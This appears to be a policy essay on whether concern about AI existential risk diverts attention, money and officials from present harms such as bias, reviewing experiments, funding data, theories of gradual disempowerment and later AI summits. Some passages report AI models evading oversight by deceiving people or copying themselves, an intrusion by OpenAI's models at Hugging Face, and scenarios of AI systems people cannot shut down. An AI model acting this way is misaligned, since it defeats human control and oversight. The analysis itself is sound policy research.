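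As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

If these headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The table shows whether they did. A low P-value means a result this strong would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

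| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

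The only negative estimate of the seven comes from the second experiment, where people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This result was clearly significant before the correction but narrowly missed the usual threshold afterwards. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. At the 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

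The fall in perceived impact was probably due to chance, since the third experiment was larger and found a slight rise. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so an effect specific to Britain remains possible.

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. This conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title. The experiments found no consistent distraction, but reading a few headlines is not equivalent to years of exposure to news, and by 2024 many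 people in the control group had presumably already heard that AI might cause extinction.

Participants also don't have to choose between risks when they rate them. They can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a minister has to divide a limited budget between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank outcomes in the first two experiments, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

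Grunewald's data from 2023 also suggest that interest in present harms continued. After that spring's warnings, Google searches for well-known critics of AI, such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and for organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute mostly stayed about level or rose. Critics also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender all had sudden jumps around that time or soon after.

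Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of growing interest in AI generally. For most topics, his model found no effect distinguishable from zero. But when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), the model estimated that searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Grunewald said the model was not accurate, because it probably left out other causes of these searches, and he called the result weak evidence. He also disclosed that his own work was closer to the existential risk side.

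Existential risk did not dominate the news either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them, compared with 50.6% for societal risks and 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. The share for existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%. It was also higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

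These figures make it hard to believe that extinction was "stealing all the attention" in the press, at least up to late 2024. However, the sample includes only free English-language articles, and none from Latin America. A language model sorted the articles and put about 15% of a test sample into clearly wrong categories. "Societal risks" also include predictions, such as AI taking over jobs, so they are not all present harms. Most importantly, the percentages are averages over almost three years, so they cannot show whether coverage of bias or jobs fell when coverage of extinction rose in the spring of 2023, as it would have if one distracted from the other.

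Talk of extinction doesn't seem to mobilise people, which is another reason to doubt that it crowds out everything else. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

### Money and research effort

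Public opinion is a poor guide to what funders and researchers do. To establish that existential risk has diverted resources from present harms, critics need to show that work on those harms got less than it would have otherwise, not just a smaller share of the total. Suppose foundations spend $10 million a year on AI bias, and a new donor adds $10 million for work on catastrophes. The share going to bias falls from 100% to 50%, but work on bias still gets $10 million. If one of the foundations then moves $3 million from bias to catastrophes, work on bias loses $3 million.

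Grunewald found no early sign of such losses. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, compared with about $114,000 a year under the foundation's 2021 grant. The foundation also increased its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another organisation concerned with present harms. Grunewald warned that foundations can take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities. He thought the figures ruled out only the worst and most immediate outcomes, and they are weak evidence about funding three years later.

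These grants are tiny compared with the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute has received for work on existential risk, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The two sides have very unequal resources, but that doesn't show that one drew money away from the other. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, or kept the money.

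Silva provides newer evidence on research effort, using language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew more slowly, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of each year's total. At the seven mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers by 2025, while safety reached 6.4%.

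Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed ethics, and at mainstream conferences it clearly has. But the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, so safety looks more like a new field growing alongside ethics than a sign that researchers are abandoning present harms. Ethics might have grown even faster without the competition, but the paper counts can't show whether it would have.

Growth in safety research is also a poor measure of attention to catastrophe. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, around highly capable systems, but 72% of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva and Oduro classified papers using only titles and abstracts, and they left out journals, workshops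 and company reports, where more of this work may appear.

A count of papers on AI bias gives the critics slightly more support. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, found 53 such papers from 2021 and 145 from 2023, but only 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. Growth almost stopped just as safety research began to grow quickly. But they found some of these papers by following citations, which tends to miss recent work, so the true figures for 2024 and 2025 may be higher.

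A better test would follow individual researchers and funders. Investigators could count how many of those who published on AI ethics before 2023 had moved to safety by 2026, and compare that with movement between other fields. They could also ask applicants whether a shortage of money for ethics had changed their plans. The most useful records from funders would be their total budgets and rejected applications from before and after they began funding work on catastrophes. The distraction argument would have good support if grants for present harms fell at those foundations but not at similar ones that never funded existential risk.

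### Officials' time

The evidence about governments consists mostly of examples. Grunewald gave the most weight to Biden's executive order, which dealt with many present harms even though it came out after the warnings of spring 2023. He also listed bills in Congress on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. He counted the Bletchley Park summit as some evidence of distraction, but weaker evidence than the executive order, because an international summit has good reason to concentrate on global risks.

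Concern about catastrophe seems to have hardly distracted American state legislators from present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the reports of state AI committees with academic research on how people use computers. Of the committee reports, 44% mentioned misinformation and 27% mentioned excessive reliance on AI in decisions. None discussed AI systems pursuing their own goals or conflicting with human values, compared with 48% of the relevant academic papers. Counting the reports that mention a risk measures attention only roughly, and states may leave loss of control to the federal government.

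Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle whether attention to catastrophe distracts institutions, because their participants weren't allocating budgets, managing staff or writing laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Officials may also respond less to the public than to the scientists and executives they meet.

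Staffing records would be a much better test of whether attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms than speeches or the number of times a report mentions a risk. In Britain, they could show whether the civil servants who organised the 2023 summit had previously worked on bias or employment, and whether anyone took over that work. The source of funding for the government's £100 million taskforce matters for the same reason. If the Treasury provided new money, other AI programmes need not have lost any funding, but they did if the technology department moved the money from them.

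Timing alone would not show that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms, because governments drop subjects for many reasons. Britain's AI institute later dropped bias from its work, for example, but a change in political priorities could have caused that without any fear of extinction. Internal documents might show which alternatives officials considered and why they rejected them. Researchers could also compare regulators that took on frontier AI work with similar ones in the same country that did not. If the two groups' budgets had otherwise changed in the same way, but only the regulators with the new work cut back on discrimination cases, distraction would be the likely explanation.

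## Arguments that the two kinds of risk are connected

According to the distraction argument, catastrophe and social harm compete for attention. Some researchers disagree, either because they think social harms can build up into an existential catastrophe or because they think the same policies can reduce both kinds of risk. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, even if biased software never threatens civilisation, independent auditors might be useful for both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous general model.

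### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually have a large combined effect.

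Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an invented scenario set in 2040. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each user, and fake content spreads through the news until rational public debate is almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a document, or a message from a friend, is genuine. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many stop expressing dissent, and profiling software leads to unfair treatment of some groups. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and attempts to pay everyone a basic income have fallen short.

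None of this is existential by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people don't trust the officials trying to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The shock in this scenario is a cyberattack, one of the misuse risks on the Bletchley Park agenda. Kasirzadeh argues that the damage from such an attack depends partly on how much trust, employment and political stability a society has left. A government could therefore reduce catastrophic risk by preventing attacks or by keeping society able to recover from them.

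One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Greater connection explains why a collapse could spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and most economies did recover from the pandemic. Irreversibility is the least developed part of her scenario. She also mentions a weaker hypothesis that is much easier to defend, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential.

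### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a collapse or an AI system that plots to take power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because institutions need people. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century.

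Governments also rely on taxes from citizens' work, on officials to apply the law, and on soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

Suppose a government raises £70 of every £100 of its revenue from taxes on wages, and workers strike against a law that restricts protest. The strike soon threatens most of the government's revenue. If AI companies instead paid £90 of every £100 and machines ran the ports and offices, the government could ignore the same strike. The workers could still vote, but their representatives might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

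People might see this happening and still fail to stop it. A firm that kept human managers would lose business to faster, cheaper rivals, and a country that limited automation would risk falling behind others. Some remedies could create new problems. If the state gave everyone an income from AI profits, citizens would have money to spend but would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

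| | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Recognisable harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and surveillance | Useful AI that takes over people's work and decisions |
| Does it need a final shock? | Yes | No |
| How it ends | Institutions collapse | Institutions keep working but stop serving people |

The two theories can imply different policies. Making AI fairer and more reliable would remove some of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it might speed up disempowerment, because people would hand more decisions to systems they trusted. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues fear, people might be richer than ever for a long time, with less crime and better public services. Later, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses had outbid them.

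### A long causal chain

Both theories depend on many steps, and small disagreements about each step compound. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance of happening. At 80% per step, the chance is about 33%. Nobody can reliably tell 50% from 80% for a step such as "surveillance weakens democracy", so two reasonable people could disagree by a factor of ten. The total risk may be higher than the chance of any one sequence, since other sequences could lead to the same result.

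Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, such as meaningful opposition from society. People have often resisted disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers won rules on AI after a strike in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but expect that a government with AI surveillance and automated forces could suppress it. That is a good reply about the final stages of disempowerment, but it is less convincing about the early stages, when firms and governments still need people and can still be hurt by strikes.

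Some direct evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to find those that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users who sent personal messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

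In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A change in who left feedback could explain this. Users also approved of conversations with such cases more often than average, which fits the idea that people may welcome losing influence as it happens. But letting a chatbot write a love letter is very different from losing influence over a government. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

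Better evidence will be hard to get. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains that gradual harms lack a single striking event, have several possible causes and are difficult to measure. If someone becomes isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Li and colleagues want researchers to follow users over time instead of judging answers one at a time. They don't claim that the harms are existential. They rightly say that the difficulty of detecting a harm is no evidence that it is absent, but it is no evidence that the harm exists either.

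Researchers can make the theories easier to test by breaking them into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart in which AI displaces workers, who eventually cannot afford basic needs. Economists can track jobs, wages and household incomes along this path. The fall in young Americans' employment in occupations exposed to AI would fit the first step, but it would also fit many futures in which people keep their political influence.

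### How far "existential" can stretch

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group use "existential" in its strict sense, unlike Kamala Harris. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A harm can last for decades without meeting this test. For example, apartheid in South Africa lasted more than forty years before people ended it.

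If any social harm counted as existential because it might contribute to a collapse, the word would no longer help governments set priorities. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, but she leaves open how to decide when they have built up to a critical level. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* similarly argues that if AI gradually makes existing problems worse, as "slow-moving disaster" arguments claim, serious harm is more likely than existential harm. Serious harm is reason enough to act, and the experts in the 2025 Delphi study rated the centralisation of power as a potential catastrophe without having to call it existential.

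### Sorting risks by who is responsible

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) use a decision tree to sort harms to society by who created the AI, what the creators expected and whether they intended harm. This classification does not divide social risk from existential risk.

| Question about the creators | Answer | Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable? | No | Diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading algorithms interact and crash the stock market, as in 2010 |
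| Did they expect a major effect on society? | No | Bigger than expected | A private collection of machine-written hate speech leaks online |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | No | Worse than expected | An email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust each other |
| Did they intend harm? | No | Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable product that it has reason to think is harmful |
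| Did they act for a state? | No | Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists adapt a delivery drone to carry explosives |
| Did they act for a state? | Yes | State weaponisation | An army uses drones for mass killing |

In one of Critch and Russell's two stories about diffusion of responsibility, employers use a free tool to predict whether applicants will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some start stealing to survive. The police use the same tool to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more of these people, and the tool then rates them as even riskier.

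In the other story, companies automate their management and trade mainly with other automated companies. Eventually they can supply each other without human workers or customers. By the time they are using up farmland, water and oxygen that people need, people depend on them too much to shut them down easily. In both stories, whether the harm is discrimination or possible extinction, nobody is clearly responsible for the whole process, so regulating one company at a time would not be enough.

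The taxonomy also shows a gap in the summit's agenda, which included criminal weaponisation but left out weaponisation by states. The taxonomy's main weakness is its focus on AI's creators. When a terrorist misuses an ordinary chatbot, the developer did not intend harm, so someone following the tree strictly would never reach the criminal weaponisation category. A similar problem arises when an employer uses a sound tool unfairly. To cover such cases, governments would need to ask the same questions about the people who use AI.

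### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that people worried about present harms and those worried about long-term risks should cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. Such an agreement is useful when people urgently need to act but cannot resolve their disagreement soon. For example, governments with very different philosophies agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

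Stix and Maas suggest four areas for such agreements:

- standards for publishing AI research that others could misuse
- rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- protection of people's political autonomy from manipulation and surveillance

One person might support limits on surveillance because it violates privacy today, and another because it could let a future government impose its values forever. Stix and Maas argue that policymakers will take the two communities more seriously if they present a joint proposal. They cite scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles, agreed on concrete goals and contributed to a 1972 treaty. The example shows that a united group can succeed, but a few historical cases cannot show how often groups succeed because they are united.

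They also describe how such an agreement can fail. It can break down when AI changes and the hidden disagreement starts to matter. It can end a debate that would have produced a better policy. It can also be too vague to commit anyone to anything, as with a phrase like "responsible AI development". They therefore want agreements on specific policies. Incident reporting, independent audits and developer liability are specific enough to test on both a biased hiring tool and a dangerous general model.

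#### Incident reporting

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to DLA Piper (2025), these include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, although companies have criticised many of the terms as vague. Suppliers must report an incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it or probably did, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it (RGPD, *Article 73*).

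The main difficulty with a hiring tool is noticing that an incident has occurred. Each rejection may look reasonable on its own, so someone has to compare men's and women's selection rates before there is anything to report. The report then needs to reach people who understand discrimination. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, authorities must notify the bodies that enforce fundamental rights about incidents involving those rights.

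A dangerous general model can cause a much more obvious incident, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Freshfields notes that under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report incidents to the EU's AI Office. Reporting near misses is especially important for these models, because it may be too late to learn from the first real catastrophe. A definition of incidents based on actual harm could miss a model that escapes from a test environment without damaging anything.

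The reports also need different rules on secrecy, because publishing a hiring tool's selection rates would help applicants, while publishing exactly how a model escaped might help attackers. Neither kind of report works well for the slow build-up of harm that Kasirzadeh describes, which may not be traceable to a single incident or supplier.

#### Independent audit

An auditor of a hiring tool needs applicants' results, data on their race, sex and age, and knowledge of statistics and employment law, but may not need to look inside the model. Missing data can make an audit impossible, as Britain's welfare department found when it tried to test its fraud model for bias by ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should make such audits easier.

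An auditor of a general model needs access to it, plenty of computing power, and specialists who can judge whether its answers would help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The auditor also needs to finish the most important tests before release, whereas much of the bias in a hiring tool can be measured only after employers start using it.

Both kinds of auditor can fail because a system is too opaque. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, an outside organisation investigates a company whose automated experiments harm its users. The investigators cannot understand the system, so they find no fault and the harm continues. Methods for understanding how models work would help both. Kasirzadeh considers this research an example of tools developed for social risks that have also become useful for existential ones.

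The two audits need different rules about which systems to cover. Critch and Russell cite a proposal by Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, that American companies report computing clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A threshold like this would cover many advanced general models but would miss a hiring tool that a small firm trained on one computer. For hiring tools, it makes more sense to base the audit requirement on the decision the tool influences.

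#### Developer liability

Liability makes developers pay for harm their products cause, which gives them a reason to take care. An employer may be legally responsible for discrimination without being able to see why its hiring tool rejects women. The developer is best able to fix the tool, and would have a reason to do so if it had to share the cost. But each applicant's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, so applicants would need to be able to sue as a group and obtain the tool's records.

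The damage from a dangerous general model may be more than its developer can pay. Suppose a company worth £10 billion has a 1% chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £10 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected cost is only £100 million. Liability would therefore give it a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. After an extinction, nobody could sue at all. Governments would need to add rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as compulsory insurance or a licence to release the model. Courts would also have to decide how much a developer should pay when a criminal misused its product.

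Liability is least useful where many companies contribute to a harm, as in the 2010 market crash. It might deter makers of hiring tools fairly well but do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, in which each company may be acting legally and pleasing its customers.

#### Whether a joint agenda would serve either side

These differences give some support to critics who think a joint agenda would serve neither side well. A single regulator might spend most of its budget on security specialists because escaped models attract press coverage, and leave hiring tools to a few overworked staff. It might also write one general test that was too weak for dangerous models and too expensive for small software firms. Some demands, such as a pause on frontier development or a ban on police facial recognition, have no joint version. Their supporters would gain little from measures aimed at the other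 kind of risk, such as audits of hiring tools or tests for biological weapons.

Stix and Maas don't ask the two communities to merge, and they accept that some projects will matter to only one of them. Their proposal is most convincing for legal powers that both communities need, such as those to demand a company's records, protect employees who report dangers and order the withdrawal of a harmful product. Equality and security specialists could use the same powers with separate budgets, tests and rules on secrecy.

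## The two framings in later summits, institutes and laws

Since 2023, governments have mostly written the two framings into separate texts instead of creating powers that cover both. A minister can easily mention every harm from AI in a speech, but it is harder to cover them all in an institute's remit, which determines whom it hires, or in a legal definition, which determines which companies have obligations.

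### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The three summits after Bletchley Park all had wider themes.

| Summit | Stated themes | Main text | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A leaders' declaration and a ministers' statement | 10 countries and the EU for the declaration, 27 countries and the EU for the statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
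| New Delhi, February 2026 | People, planet and progress | The New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States, China, Britain and the EU |

At the Seoul summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". But the summit texts, collected in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), are much more specific about safety. Ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

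The Seoul summit therefore set a task and a deadline for work on the narrow framing, but not for inclusivity. Ministers wanted countries to share the benefits of AI equitably, promised to promote AI education and encouraged work on retraining, but they set no date or measure of progress. The Seoul texts mention human rights and gender diversity but not bias, discrimination or job loss, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had listed fairness and bias mitigation. Michelle Donelan, still Britain's technology secretary, described the agreements as the beginning of "phase two of the AI safety agenda", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

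France gave social questions more attention. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the future of work among the five themes of the Paris statement. The signatories planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Current AI, a new foundation for AI in the public interest, started with $400 million. These measures were more concrete than anything on work or access in the Seoul texts, though observatories can study job losses but not prevent them. The statement did not include the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. President Emmanuel Macron also announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, more than 200 times the foundation's starting budget.

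The United States, which has the most frontier developers, and Britain refused to sign the statement, the most detailed summit text on work. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety" (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). American officials objected to the statement's references to international governance, which they associated with excessive regulation. Many observers thought that its language on inclusive AI and digital divides would have put off the Trump administration anyway. Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security.

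A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The first count of endorsers was 86 countries and two international organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026), and a later total was 91 (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The declaration's seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, social empowerment and skills development (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

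CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, quotes a passage on the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and notes that this fits the Trump administration's position. That may explain why the United States signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris. At the same summit, the American delegation called for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

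The signatures also weaken the argument that the Bletchley Park agenda had to be narrow to bring in both China and the United States. China signed neither of the Seoul texts, which were the most detailed on catastrophic risk, but it signed the broader ones in Paris and New Delhi. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Weak commitments probably did more than a narrow agenda to get both countries to sign.

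### Whether breadth meant action on inequality

The New Delhi summit mostly turned towards growth and adoption. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the summit a "grand success" and said the country had secured more than $250 billion in commitments for infrastructure. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the figure at $200 billion. Investors are behind these commitments, whereas a promise to spread the benefits of AI has no budget unless a government adds one.

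Other meetings in 2026 had similar priorities. In September the G20, a group of large economies, produced a text that begins with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth and later discusses the workforce. The text is reproduced in the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). G20 members, including China and Russia, also endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding framework backed by the United States that favours light regulation and advises against new regulatory agencies. By contrast, at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, the secretary-general called for a global governance system, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

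The best defence of the New Delhi approach is that access to AI is a question of equality. If fewer than 10% of people in a country use AI, its government may reasonably care more about chips, training and local-language models than about audits of software that few employers have bought. Microsoft said at the summit that it was on track to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade in bringing AI to lower-income countries. That investment could do more to narrow the gap between countries than adding more text on fairness.

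But wider access does little to reduce injustice, and it can make inequality within a country worse. A new data centre doesn't help a woman whom a hiring tool has wrongly rejected. If more employers adopt such tools without checking them, more applicants will be wrongly rejected. A country's use of AI can also grow while most of the profits go abroad.

Catastrophic risk also became less prominent at the summits. The joint text in Paris left out the Seoul thresholds, and in New Delhi safety and trust was one of seven pillars. Much of the 2023 dispute was about whether governments would put catastrophes or social harms first, but the later summits put economic growth ahead of both.

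### The International AI Safety Report

The most useful product of the Bletchley Park summit was a scientific report on frontier AI, which was broader than the summit's agenda. Governments commissioned it at the summit, and an interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio, appeared on 29 January 2025.

They covered general-purpose AI and sorted its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two categories include the summit's main subjects, biological and cyber attacks and loss of control, but also sexual deepfakes and unreliable advice. Systemic risks come from AI's spread through society and include labour market disruption, environmental harm from training large models, and dependence on a few suppliers, which could let one failure affect many organisations at once.

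The scopes probably differ because summit organisers choose what to discuss, while scientists have to describe the risks of general-purpose AI. Organisers can leave job losses off a two-day agenda because another forum is discussing them, but the scientists still have to include them.

Bengio and his colleagues also described an "evidence dilemma" that applies to both framings. Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait, they may act too late. Policymakers usually hear about this dilemma in connection with loss of control, but it applies equally to young workers' job prospects. By the time economists can separate the effect of AI on junior jobs from that of interest rates, several years of graduates may have missed out on a first job in their profession.

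The report's influence on policy has been modest. It assesses evidence and leaves recommendations to governments, and the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition. That edition was also narrower and no longer covered bias. Governments can quote the report selectively. In February 2025 the British technology secretary cited its warning about loss of control in a letter confirming that the country's AI institute would not focus on bias, although the edition he cited also covered bias.

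### Britain's institute drops bias

Rishi Sunak had given the institute a much wider remit in 2023. It would examine risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Meyer reports that the institute did look at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and that it invited applications for research grants on these subjects.

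Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department said the renamed institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks with security implications, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He added that AI's capabilities in areas relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He also wrote that his department was addressing bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition, and through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that AI systems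 are trustworthy).

Kyle also claimed in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise said it had focused on security from the start. They were right about most of its work, which had always included tests for biological and cyber capabilities. But Sunak's remit and the grant programme show that the institute was also meant to address social harms, so the government did narrow its role.

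Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its own institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. His main objection was that the government had promised to tackle these harms through its institute, and it was "unclear if there’s still a plan" to do so.

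Kyle's letter gave Birtwistle only a weak answer. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which the previous government had launched in October 2023, offered up to £400,000 for projects that reduce bias. The taskforce that became the institute had £100 million, 250 times as much. A competition can help someone build a better tool, but its organisers can't inspect an employer's software or a welfare department's fraud model. This was the division-of-labour argument again, now applied within a single ministry, and it had the same fault as in 2023.

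There is still a good case for specialisation. People who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen aren't necessarily good at discrimination law, and equality regulators have legal powers that the institute lacks. The strongest argument against it is the institute's access to some frontier models before release, which those regulators don't have. The institute could measure how a model treats job applicants with different names and pass the results to a regulator without becoming a regulator itself.

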